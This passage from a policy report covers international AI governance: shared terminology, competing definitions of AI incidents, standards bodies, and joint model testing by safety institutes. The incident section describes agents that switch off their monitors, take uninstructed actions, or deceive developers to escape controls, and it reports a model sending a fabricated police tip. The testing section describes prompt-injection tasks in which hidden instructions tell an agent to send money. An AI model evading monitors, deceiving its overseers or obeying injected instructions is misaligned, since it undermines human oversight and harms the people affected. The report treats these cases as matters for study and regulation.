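The United States and the EU made the most ambitious attempt to agree on shared terms. In June 2021 they set up the Trade and Technology Council, whose American chairs included the secretaries of state and commerce. The council's *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022) created three expert groups: one to agree on terms, one to work on standards and tools, and one to track risks. The two sides hoped to later develop compatible tests and a public collection of ways to measure AI systems.

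The roadmap did not try to resolve the main legal disagreements. It acknowledged that the two sides might differ on who should assess risks and on how much should be voluntary, and said the shared measurements would not constrain either side's regulators. The European Commission's *Stakeholder Event on the EU-U.S. TTC Joint Roadmap for Trustworthy AI* (2023) said more bluntly that the council "will not produce standards".

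The experts presented 65 definitions in 2023 and asked for public comments over four weeks that autumn, receiving 34 contributions. The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence, Second Edition*, from April 2024, amended 24 terms and added 13, including "AI system", which uses the OECD's wording. Nobody had commented on 24 of the original terms. The experts saw this as evidence of an emerging consensus, but with so few contributions, it may only mean that nobody had looked at those terms closely.

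*The consumer perspective on the joint EU US roadmap on AI* (2023) raised a democratic objection even to this modest project. It warned that officials could pre-empt legislators if they defined "bias" too narrowly before the EU had passed its AI Act. The final definition is broad, describing bias as a system's "differential treatment of different groups", and harmful bias and discrimination have separate entries.

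A drawback of the broad EU-US definition is that both laboratories could cite it for their opposite verdicts on the hiring tool, even though one compared error rates and the other compared selections. The experts had agreed on a term without agreeing on how to measure it. The experts treated "trustworthy AI" similarly, joining the EU's three components (lawful, ethical and robust) to the AI RMF's list of characteristics.

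The council last met at ministerial level in April 2024. In March 2025, *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump* (2025), from the Polish research institute PISM, predicted that it would lose importance. Two months later a French think tank called it "effectively dormant", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Think Tank* (2025).

Nothing equivalent has replaced the council. In June 2026 a Commission delegation went to Washington for what the Commission called a dialogue about a possible future dialogue, with AI on the agenda, according to the Armenian news site mitk.am. Scott (2026), in *The EU and US Can’t Agree on Tech — or Trust*, found that EU and US policies were moving closer, including on AI, while trust between the two sides was falling. He traces much of the distrust to the White House's attempt to annex Greenland early that year. Atlantic Council's *Transatlantic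 cooperation on AI and national security* describes a grand agreement on AI as unfeasible for now. Anyone may still use the council's definitions, but without the working groups nobody is responsible for updating them. They contain no entry for an AI agent or an incident.

### What counts as an incident

Governments can use the word "incident" to mean different things, which matters because reporting duties depend on it. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* gave American developers a new definition. The document contains ten voluntary practices, in five stages, for companies that train or test AI agents.

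A developer prepares by limiting what its agents can reach and building a way to stop them. To detect trouble, it monitors the agents and tests the monitors. It responds to an incident by shutting down the affected agents and keeping the logs and model weights as evidence. To recover, it checks that its strengthened controls would have caught the problem, perhaps by replaying the event, and then restarts. In the last stage, reporting, developers should first make any reports the law requires and may then share further details with CAISSI and the NSA, according to National Law Review.

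The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one or more agents taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise human oversight or the operator's limits on the task. Harm isn't necessary. An event that could foreseeably have become an incident is a near-miss. If an attacker tricks the agent with hidden instructions (prompt injection), the agencies treat its actions as instructed, so the event isn't a control incident, though it may still be a cybersecurity incident under federal law.

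The other three definitions depend mostly on harm. Under the EU AI Act, a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights. The OECD's 2024 definition lists similar harms but mostly omits the word "serious". The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a "hazard".

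California's definition of "critical safety incident" is the narrowest. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as death or injury after a developer loses control of a model or someone tampers with or steals its weights. It also covers a model's deception of its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk.

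| Event | US control incident | EU serious incident | California critical safety incident | OECD incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent in training switches off its monitor to finish a task, and nobody is hurt | Yes | No | Only with deception and a materially higher catastrophic risk | No, but perhaps a hazard |
| Hidden instructions make an agent empty a small firm's bank account | No | Arguably, if the loss is serious harm to property | No | Yes |
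| The hiring tool unlawfully rejects women | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Thieves copy a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No | No | No | No, but perhaps a hazard |
| Without instruction, an agent evades its controls and shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the model is above 10^26 operations | Yes |

Only the hospital case falls under all four definitions. The theft falls under none of them, although the EU's Code of Practice separately requires developers of the most capable models to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights.

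Real cases are just as hard to classify. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that an Anthropic model sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and that nobody noticed for 72 days. The tip looks like a control incident, but probably not a serious incident in the EU or a critical one in California. According to the article, four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October. Its writer, who co-founded the security company Mitiga, counts over 80. He has an interest in a high number because he sells security services, but without a common definition it is hard to say which figure is right.

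Two American developers could also count differently from each other. The agencies' definition covers only "significant" actions, and the agencies asked each developer to set its own scale of severity for now, leaving a common scale for future work.

NIST has not settled its own terms for AI incidents either. In slides for a May 2026 workshop, it proposed two classes: attacks on AI systems, and harm from their misuse or malfunction. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice about its November report, announced an update to its general cybersecurity incident guidance. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, Part A of the update would cover cybersecurity, and a possible Part B would cover misuse and malfunction. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that workshop participants had asked for consistent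 terms and common reporting formats.

Part B would be the natural place to match the EU and OECD definitions, since all three would concern harm. The October practices are voluntary and cover mostly different events, so they are a poor starting point for matching those definitions or for the federal guidance that California could accept in place of its own reporting rules.

Governments could make reporting easier without sharing a single definition if they agreed on what a developer should record, such as what the agent did, who instructed it, which model was involved and what harm followed. Each authority could then apply its own test to the same record. American and Chinese officials, who have discussed notifying each other of serious incidents, would need to agree on at least these details.

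### The Hiroshima reporting form

The number of crosswalks grows quickly when every pair of regimes needs its own. The earlier comparison of rules for advanced models covered eight regimes, which would need 28 crosswalks (8 × 7 ÷ 2). With a common form, they would need only eight, one from each regime to the form.

Two frameworks that each partly match the AI RMF may not match each other, so using the AI RMF as a hub to infer the remaining pairs is unreliable. Suppose one framework requires bias tests and event logs, a second requires event logs and security checks, and a third requires only security checks. The second overlaps with both of the others, but the first and third have no requirements in common. A developer that followed the chain of matches would wrongly conclude that complying with the first framework covered at least part of the third.

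The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* is the closest thing to a common reporting form. It opened in February 2025 for companies to report how they follow the G7's 2023 code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, part of what members call the Hiroshima process. The original questionnaire covered seven subjects, including how a company identifies risks, secures its systems and labels AI-made content, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*.

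In May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched a second version, which is simpler for small companies and also covers AI agents. It has separate questions for organizations that develop models, build applications or deploy them.

By the end of November 2026 the OECD's website listed 60 reports from about 44 organisations, 25 from the first round and 35 from the second. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and a preparatory school in South Korea have filed twice. The list has no reports from Meta, xAI, the large Chinese developers or any organisation from Britain or Italy, both G7 members.

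More than 50 organisations pledged in May to use the new form, and about 20 had done so six months later. Amazon, SoftBank and Mistral AI were among those that had not. Companies can file at any time, so some may be late, although the OECD had asked for reports by 1 September for its next review.

A common form makes companies' answers easier to compare, but the OECD does not verify or even screen the reports. It also states that taking part does not amount to compliance with, or equivalence to, any other framework. A regulator in Seoul could use OpenAI's report to decide which questions to ask, but it shouldn't treat the report as evidence that the answers are true.

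### Strictness and legal acceptance

Two provisions with identical wording can impose very different requirements. Map 1.5 in the AI RMF has an organisation determine and document how much risk it will tolerate. The hiring tool's developer could document that it accepts a selection ratio as low as 0.5 between the two groups, and the tool, at 0.53, would be within that limit. A country whose law set a minimum of 0.8 might use the same sentence about documenting risk tolerance, but its regulator would reject the tool. A useful crosswalk would therefore have a column for the number, deadline or test behind each provision, with "the company decides" entered where there is none.

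A crosswalk gives a developer no legal rights, even if the two frameworks match exactly in wording and strictness, because it can't bind a regulator. Someone with the authority must write the foreign or voluntary framework into law. The EU does this only for standards that it cites in its Official Journal, so a company gains no presumption of compliance by showing that the AI RMF resembles one of them.

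Texas has gone further by giving NIST's guidance legal weight. Its AI law, which took effect in January 2026, can protect a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another nationally or internationally recognised framework. A Singaporean developer that had tested its model under AI Verify could therefore cite IMDA's 2025 crosswalk in a Texas court as evidence that its work covers much of the profile, though the judge would still have to decide whether that amounts to substantial compliance.

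## Writing common standards in international bodies

A crosswalk between two documents changes neither of them. Governments that want a single text on how to test a model, or how to run a company that builds one, usually work through SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI. In December 2020, ISO listed the committee as having 31 participating countries, six published AI standards and 22 in development.

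That year the committee was starting work on ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out what a company needs to manage AI responsibly, such as policies, clear roles and regular reviews. It doesn't set performance requirements for models.

### One standard from proposal to publication

ISO and the IEC take every standard through the same stages. The table follows the joint ISO/IEC (2026) rulebook. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Newsletter No.10 (Q2 2026)* (2026), this rulebook was due to replace several separate sets of rules on 5 October.

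| Stage | What happens | What it takes to pass | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A country's standards body, or another entitled proposer, submits an outline or first draft | Two-thirds of participating members that vote, and experts from at least five of them (four in small committees) | 12-week ballot, sometimes 8 |
| Preparatory | A working group of experts writes the text | Consensus in the group | No fixed length |
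| Committee | Countries comment on the draft | Consensus, as the chair judges it | 8 to 16 weeks per draft |
| Enquiry | All member countries vote and comment | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks |
| Approval | Countries vote on the final text, with no more technical changes | Same as enquiry | 6 weeks |
| Publication | ISO and the IEC correct errors and publish | No vote | Up to 6 weeks |

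With the usual 12-week proposal ballot, the votes and the comment period take at least 38 weeks (12 + 8 + 12 + 6), not counting time for drafting and revision. An eight-week proposal ballot reduces the total to 34 weeks. A committee can save time by skipping the committee stage when its experts already agree, and by publishing straight after the enquiry vote when the draft needs no technical changes.

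If all 31 countries that took part in 2020, and no others, voted on an enquiry draft, eight votes against would stop it. Eight is more than a quarter of 31, so the draft would fail even though the other 23 votes are well over two-thirds. A vote against counts only if the country gives technical reasons for it. No country can block a standard alone. An American official who wants a new standard should first find four other countries willing to send experts.

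Under the rulebook, consensus means that no important part of the interests concerned keeps up its opposition on a substantial issue. It doesn't require unanimity. A persistent objector has a right to be heard but can't veto the draft, and the committee's leaders decide whether the objection is serious enough to delay it.

ISO/IEC 42001 took almost 40 months to develop. AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* dates its first stage to 26 August 2020, the enquiry draft to 9 November 2022 and publication to 18 December 2023, so about two-thirds of the time passed before the enquiry vote. The final draft (ISO/IEC, 2023) is dated 22 September 2023, nearly 37 months after the start. Under today's rules, a project lapses if it hasn't reached the approval stage after 36 months, unless it receives a single extension of up to a year, which ISO/IEC 42001 would probably have needed.

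OpenAI released ChatGPT three weeks after the enquiry draft went out. This did the standard little harm because it covers policies and reviews, which change slowly, but a standard test for hacking ability would have been out of date before countries voted on it. For subjects that are still developing, a committee can publish a Technical Specification, which needs only one eight-week ballot after the proposal stage. The rules allow competing specifications on the same subject, which suits a field where nobody yet knows the best test but could leave developers with two documents to follow.

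### The ITU and the European committee

At the ITU, governments have the final say, though companies can join and submit drafts. Most of its technical standards go through a fast procedure. Once a study group agrees on a draft, members have four weeks to comment, and the text passes if nobody raises a substantive objection. A format for labelling AI images could pass this way in weeks and attract little attention. Texts with policy or regulatory implications, such as one on how police should use facial recognition, take longer. Governments get at least three months to reply, and 70% of the replies must favour going ahead. Even then, one government can stop the text by objecting at the study group's meeting.

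The European Commission requests standards to support EU law. It made its first request for the AI Act in 2023 and replaced that request in 2025. CEN and CENELEC, private organisations made up of national standards bodies, write the standards through a joint committee, JTC 21, set up in June 2021. Seven Commission officials were registered as observers when the Commission answered an inquiry from the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The observers explain the law and comment on drafts, but they have no vote and can't dictate technical content.

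The Commission exercises its power at the end of the process, when it checks each finished standard against the law and decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal. Citation gives the standard legal effect across the EU in one step. An ISO or ITU standard has no legal effect until a legislator, regulator or customer gives it some.

### Why the European standards are late

CEN and CENELEC were to deliver the AI Act standards by August 2025, a year before the duties on high-risk systems were originally due to start. Euronews (2025) reported in April that the standards would not be ready until 2026.

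Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, attributes the delay partly to the amount of work the standards bodies had to do with limited resources and little time. JTC 21 was also one of the largest European standards committees in memory. CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* (2025) reports that the committee had more than 300 experts from 24 countries in May 2025, with over 1,000 more in national committees. Finally, the AI Act contains requirements that no existing international standard covers, so the experts couldn't simply copy ISO's work.

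More staff alone would not have solved the problem. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts for the Commission and found faults in the requirements' level of detail, the standards' scope and how the standards fitted together. Experts who misjudge how much detail the Commission wants may have to start again after months of work.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted what their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called an exceptional package of measures. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The package also cut the number of stages before publication. According to the law firm CMS, several members of the technical committee warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Smith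 describes heated debates over working methods and who may take part.

The Commission cited the first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, a year later. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) dates the announcement to 19 October 2026. If the provider of a high-risk system follows the standard, the provider is now presumed to comply with Article 17 of the AI Act, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains. The standard covers how the developer of the hiring tool should organise its checks, but not how accurate the tool must be or what data the developer may train it on.

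Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the postponed duties on hiring tools begin on 2 December 2027. If CEN and CENELEC meet their target for the other standards, the Commission will have about eleven months before then to review and cite them. Companies need part of that time to change their products, so another delay of even six months would leave many of them to interpret the law on their own.

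Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself when standards are missing or inadequate. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so yet, but might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

### NIST's attempts to speed up the work

In March 2025 NIST began a pilot project to shorten the drafting that precedes a formal ballot. Companies and researchers had told the agency that AI standards must come sooner and draw on more kinds of expertise. NIST concedes that the two aims are hard to meet at once. To pursue both, it writes a detailed "zero draft" with public input and then offers it to a standards body as a proposal. For each topic, the agency publishes an outline, collects comments, publishes a full draft and revises it.

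NIST chose two of the four topics it first offered. In July 2026, it published a full draft on the first, how developers should document their models and datasets for the public. Comments closed on 16 September, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). For the second topic, testing and evaluation, NIST (2025) asked for comments on an outline by September 2025, but at the end of July 2026 the project's page still listed only an outline.

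The first full draft took 16 months, and NIST still had to revise it before any standards body could vote. ISO/IEC 42001 took about 26 months to go from its first stage to an enquiry draft, so starting with a NIST draft may save only a modest amount of time. Jesse Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts* presents the project as a way of submitting a text "at an advanced stage". A body that receives such a text must still hold its own ballots and can rewrite it. The project may do more to increase NIST's influence than to save time, since committees probably find it easier to amend a complete text than to replace it.

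The testing draft will also be limited in scope, helping organisations plan their tests but not focusing on specific methods. Two laboratories could both follow it and still reach opposite verdicts on the hiring tool. GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026) reports that Dunietz said at a conference in May 2026 that the standards community had "barely got our hands around" how to evaluate older predictive systems. Hiring tools are often systems of that kind.

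CAISI's AI Agent Standards Initiative of February 2026 has three pillars:

- industry-led standards for agents, and American leadership in international standards bodies
- open-source protocols that let agents work with other systems
- research on the security and identity of agents

The first outputs were mostly requests for advice. NIST asked for information on agent security by 9 March. It also asked for comments by 2 April on a paper about how to identify agents and decide what they may do. It planned meetings from April on what stops particular industries from adopting AI. By May, according to GovCIO Media, CAISI was working on agents in healthcare, finance and education. None of these is a standard, but a committee could use the answers to decide what to standardise first.

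The pillar on protocols may bring results sooner, because a protocol can spread without a vote. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to outside tools and data, in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google both announced support for it within about five months. But governments have less influence over standards that spread this way. A Japanese regulator, for example, can vote on an ISO draft through its national body, but it has no comparable say over a protocol that programmers have already adopted.

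### How much influence China has

The AI Action Plan criticized Chinese companies for trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Some critics go further and say China dominates the standards bodies. Evidence for that claim could come from the posts Chinese officials hold, the proposals China makes and the texts that other countries adopt.

Chinese nationals have led ISO (Zhang Xiaogang, 2015 to 2017), the ITU (Zhao Houlin, 2015 to 2022) and the IEC (Shu Yinbiao, 2020 to 2022). An American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, has led the ITU since January 2023. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, lists ANSI, the American member of ISO, as the committee's secretariat. The rulebook requires secretariats and project leaders to set national interests aside, but committee leaders have some discretion, especially in deciding when a draft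 has consensus.

The number of AI standards China proposes reflects its effort more than its control, because at ISO and the IEC each proposal needs a two-thirds majority and experts from several countries. The ITU's fast procedure offers less protection, since a text can pass if nobody objects within four weeks. American officials who worry about Chinese influence therefore have more reason to watch the ITU than SC 42, the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI.

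The best evidence of a country's influence would be a count that traces each published AI standard to the country that proposed it and shows how much of the original wording survived. Posts and proposals can't replace that count, so the claim that China dominates AI standards is unproven, and the voting rules make it unlikely at ISO and the IEC. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) listed China as one of 25 participating members at the May meeting of SC 42's parent committee, where China and the United States each have one vote.

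The US government also wants other countries to use its standards. CyberScoop's *US wants to push its view of AI cybersecurity standards* (2026) reports that Alexandra Seymour, an official in the national cyber director's office, said the administration would use diplomacy to promote American AI cybersecurity standards. If China's efforts are a reason to distrust a Chinese draft, European or Indian experts could distrust an American draft for the same reason, but they would do better to judge the text of each draft.

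### Should engineers decide questions of rights?

JTC 21 is writing the details of parts of the AI Act that protect fundamental rights. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work. It wanted the public to be able to see the experts' employers, the consultants' clients and the minutes.

The complaint relies on two rulings by the EU's highest court. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in giving people access to them. The Commission replies that these rulings don't cover drafts or minutes, because a draft has no legal effect until the Commission cites the finished standard. It adds that publishing drafts and minutes would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial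 interests, and that it doesn't hold the experts' affiliations.

Access after citation comes too late for anyone who wants to change the text, even if the Commission is probably right that an uncited draft isn't law. Outsiders can comment during a public comment period before citation, but they can't see which interests shaped the draft. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

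It is hard to tell whether companies dominate JTC 21. The Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts. The independents might include consultants paid by technology companies, and the complainants want to know whether they do. Public-interest groups do have some influence. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer group ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for its standards work on all products, not only AI. But the Commission acknowledges that long procedures and the cost of taking part hold such groups back.

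Reading the drafts can cost money too. ISO charges 67 Swiss francs for a draft AI standard, ISO/IEC 42102, which was open for its 12-week vote in 2026. Some national bodies offer free access. British readers, for example, could read and comment on the draft of ISO/IEC 42001 with a free account.

Even if standards committees were more open, it would still be unclear whether they should make these decisions at all. The hiring tool, for example, passes a test of error rates but fails a test of selection rates. A committee that chose one of these measures, or set a minimum ratio, would be deciding how much inequality the law tolerates. Engineers can calculate either measure, but their training gives them no special authority to choose between them.

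Under the Commission's checklist, a harmonised standard should contain reproducible tests, leave no room for arbitrary choices, and avoid interpreting the law. A committee writing a fairness standard can hardly meet the last two requirements together, because setting a numerical threshold would interpret the law, and letting each company set its own would leave room for arbitrary choices.

Defenders of the system point out that elected legislators set the goals and the committee supplies only the technical means. The Commission can refuse to cite a bad standard, and the European Parliament or a member state can object even after citation. These safeguards are real, but they work by rejecting a standard, which is disruptive when companies are already waiting for it.

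It would be better for the standard to specify how to calculate and report both fairness measures, and for legislators or regulators to set the limits. This would also work better internationally, because the parent committee includes Russia and Saudi Arabia as well as France and Canada, and these countries are more likely to agree on how to count rejected applicants than on how many rejections are unjust.

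### When governments don't use the standard

Publishing a standard doesn't oblige any government to use it. The main outside pressure to do so comes from a WTO rule that governments must base their regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. Peru won a case against the EU under this rule in 2002. The EU had reserved the name "sardines" for one species of fish, although an international food standard allowed other species to carry the name with a qualifier, such as "Pacific sardines". The WTO's Appellate Body found that the EU should have based its rule on that standard, and the EU changed its law.

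The rule is more open to dispute when applied to AI. The WTO agreement doesn't list the bodies that count as international, but in 2000 WTO members adopted six principles for such bodies, including transparency, openness and consensus. The United States holds that private bodies such as IEEE, an engineers' association, can meet these principles, while the EU has preferred ISO, the IEC and the ITU. Enforcement has also weakened. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019, so a losing government can stall a case by filing one.

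Governments can often give a defensible reason for departing from an international standard. The European Commission concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 couldn't satisfy the AI Act's rules on quality management because the two texts differ on what "risk" means and on what the management system is for. In ISO's management standards, risk is the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's own objectives. In the AI Act, it is the combination of the probability and severity of harm. A company could therefore manage its own risk of a lawsuit well and still leave job applicants exposed to unfair rejection.

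Other countries have been more willing to adopt the ISO text. The Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) made it a national standard without changes. CEN and CENELEC adopted it as a European standard, and Slovenia published its version in May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *SIST EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026). But the Commission hasn't cited it for Article 17, so following it gives no presumption of compliance with that article. The developer might seek an ISO certificate to reassure customers in Delhi, then also have to follow EN 18286 if it wants that presumption for its hiring tool in the EU.

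Vague wording also makes standards less useful to regulators, and the search for consensus encourages it. A committee facing eight determined opponents can often win some over by replacing a number with a phrase such as "appropriate to the organisation". ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to assess its AI's effects on people but sets no limit on harm. An auditor can check that the assessment exists, but a regulator who needs a limit has to find one elsewhere. A repeatable test is more useful because the regulator can adopt the method and add its own limit.

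The United States has no binding federal rules on advanced models, so even a precise standard would have none to support. State law gives standards a small role. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks, but lets them choose which standards to use.

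## Testing models jointly

A written test method leaves many choices to whoever runs the test, so two competent institutes can follow it and still give the same model different scores. Governments began testing models together in 2024, partly to find out which of these choices matter.

### Why two institutes get different scores

Most evaluations give a model a set of tasks and count how many it completes. The count depends on the model's ability and on how the evaluators set up the test.

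| Choice | How it can change the score |
|---|---|
| Prompt | A model may solve more problems if the evaluator shows it solved examples or tells it to reason step by step |
| Tools | An agent that can run code or search the internet can complete tasks it would otherwise fail |
| Sampling | At a "temperature" of zero, a model picks its most probable next word; at higher settings, its answers vary from run to run |
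| Limits | A cap on time or length can stop a model before it finishes |
| Grader | A program that looks for an exact match may reject a correct answer in an unexpected format, and a model that grades answers makes mistakes of its own |
| Language | Translation can make a task easier or harder, and models are often weaker in languages with little training text |

Institutes sometimes change these conditions for reasons unrelated to measurement. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI agents had acted against real people during a hacking test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By 1 October it could resume most of its work. An agent that relies on the internet may now score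 lower on AISI's tests than it would have in July, even with the same model.

Two institutes can test the same model properly and get different scores because they want to know different things. An institute that wants to know how much damage a skilled hacker could do with the model should try many prompts and give the model good tools, while one that wants to know how the model will treat a bank's customers should write prompts as those customers would. Comparing the two scores is misleading if a regulator assumes they measure the same thing.

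### The Network's three exercises

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its ten members were institutes or government offices from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) lists four areas for cooperation: research, testing, shared ways of interpreting tests, and the inclusion of other countries. The plan for each area contains the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so each institute could decide what to share.

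The American, British and Singaporean institutes had run a pilot exercise in the weeks before the launch. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with public weights, so they did not need special access. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports the results on three public benchmarks.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all three institutes showed the model eight solved examples and had it reason step by step. But Singapore measured a score of 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The institutes exchanged code and logs, read the model's answers together, and traced the differences to limits on answer length and to how their software extracted the final answer. Fixing these problems raised Singapore's score to 96.2%, so almost all of its original 6.5-point gap with the United States came from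 how the tests were run rather than from the model's mathematical ability.

The institutes deliberately used different prompts for SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions to see whether a model will invent answers. The American team spent extra time refining detailed instructions, had the model reason step by step, and got a score of 82.7 on a scale that combines two kinds of accuracy. Singapore got 77.5 and Britain 73.3 with basic instructions and no step-by-step reasoning. Debugging would not close this gap. The institutes would have to agree on how much effort to put into getting the best out of a model, or publish the range of scores.

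The American institute also tested the model in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili, but the institute had written its examples of reasoning in English, which may have widened the gap. Members concluded that they needed native speakers to help design such tests.

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the next exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists nine of the ten members as participants and omits the United States.

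It is also missing from the list of participants in the third exercise, on AI agents, which the Network published at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025. Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the tests for hacking. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests.

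*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in detail. The tests of fraud and leaks had 79 tasks each. Most came from public benchmarks, but Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks. Members translated the tasks from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. They tested two models as agents, a large one with closed weights and a smaller one with open weights. The agents used simulated tools, so a successful fraud harmed nobody.

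What counted as a pass depended on the situation:

- If the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport, the agent had to refuse.
- If the user made an ordinary request but a file contained a hidden instruction to send money to a stranger, the agent had to ignore the instruction. Refusing the user's request was a fail.
- If the request was ambiguous, for example because two contacts had the same name, the agent could pass by asking which one the user meant.

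Two other models judged each run, and human annotators checked their verdicts. The previous exercise used only one model as a judge. The participants cared more about testing these methods than about the agents' scores, but the design has some weaknesses. The annotators could see the judges' verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree. One of the judges also came from a developer that claims support only for English. An institute that copies the design should have people grade at least a sample without seeing the judges' verdicts.

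The pass rate also depends on how "NA" runs are counted. Annotators marked a run "NA" when, for example, a technical failure made it impossible to tell whether the agent would have behaved safely. The exercise's formula includes these runs in the total. If an agent passed 100 of 158 tasks and 20 of the other runs were marked "NA", its pass rate would be 63%. An institute that left out those 20 runs would report 72% from the same data.

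### Telling a real difference from chance

Two scores can also differ by luck. Suppose institute A tests the developer's model on 200 tasks and the model solves 124, or 62%. Institute B uses 200 other tasks of the same kind, and the model solves 140, or 70%. Each score depends partly on which tasks the institute happened to choose. The standard error measures the typical size of such chance variation. For the difference between these two scores, it is

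√(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 200 + 0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.047, or 4.7 points.

The 95% confidence interval for the 8-point difference runs from roughly −1 to 17 points, or about 1.96 standard errors either side. Because the interval includes zero, chance alone could explain the gap. But a true difference of 15 points would also fit the data, so the institutes can't claim that their methods agree.

They could use more tasks. With 600 each and the same scores, the standard error would fall to 2.7 points and the interval would run from about 3 to 13. But good tasks are expensive. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, CAISSI and the company Scale AI released a 600-question chemistry benchmark in October 2026, with questions selected by experts and reviewed by evaluators with doctorates.

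A cheaper solution is a paired design, in which both institutes test the model on the *same* 200 tasks. The results might look like this:

| | B: model solves the task | B: model fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A: model solves the task** | 118 | 6 |
| **A: model fails** | 22 | 54 |

The scores are still 62% and 70%, but the institutes now know they got the same result on 172 of the 200 tasks. Only the other 28, which split 22 to 6, affect the difference. The standard error is √(22 + 6 − (22 − 6)² ÷ 200) ÷ 200, or about 2.6 points, and the interval again runs from about 3 to 13 points. In this example, 200 shared tasks give slightly more precision than 600 separate tasks per institute. The gain would be smaller if the institutes' results agreed on fewer tasks.

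The paired design also lets the engineers check the records of the 28 tasks for causes, such as B giving the model more time or A's grader rejecting correct answers. Some of the 28 differences may be random, since a model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so each institute should run every task several times. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that helps limit the number of runs by testing more where a result is uncertain and stopping where it is precise enough.

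A small margin of error shows only that an institute would probably get a similar score if it repeated the test in the same way, including any mistakes. In the pilot exercise, the American and British margins of error on the mathematics test were about half a point, yet a difference in software and length limits had moved Singapore's score by more than six points.

Sharing tasks also risks leaking them into a developer's training data, and later models may then score well because they were trained on the answers. Scale AI's head of policy told FedScoop that governments need tests that models have never encountered. Institutes could share some tasks to compare methods and keep the rest private.

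### What the members have agreed on

CAISI hosted the Network's members in San Diego in December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. The group kept the same ten members but changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the change reflected a new focus on the science of measurement.

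In February 2026 the Network published eight points of agreement, which AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. Evaluators should:

- decide what a test is for before they run it
- describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them
- match the prompts and settings to the purpose
- check the results for errors, for instance by reading transcripts
- report each evaluation separately
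- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- estimate uncertainty and make tests realistic
- consider different languages and cultures

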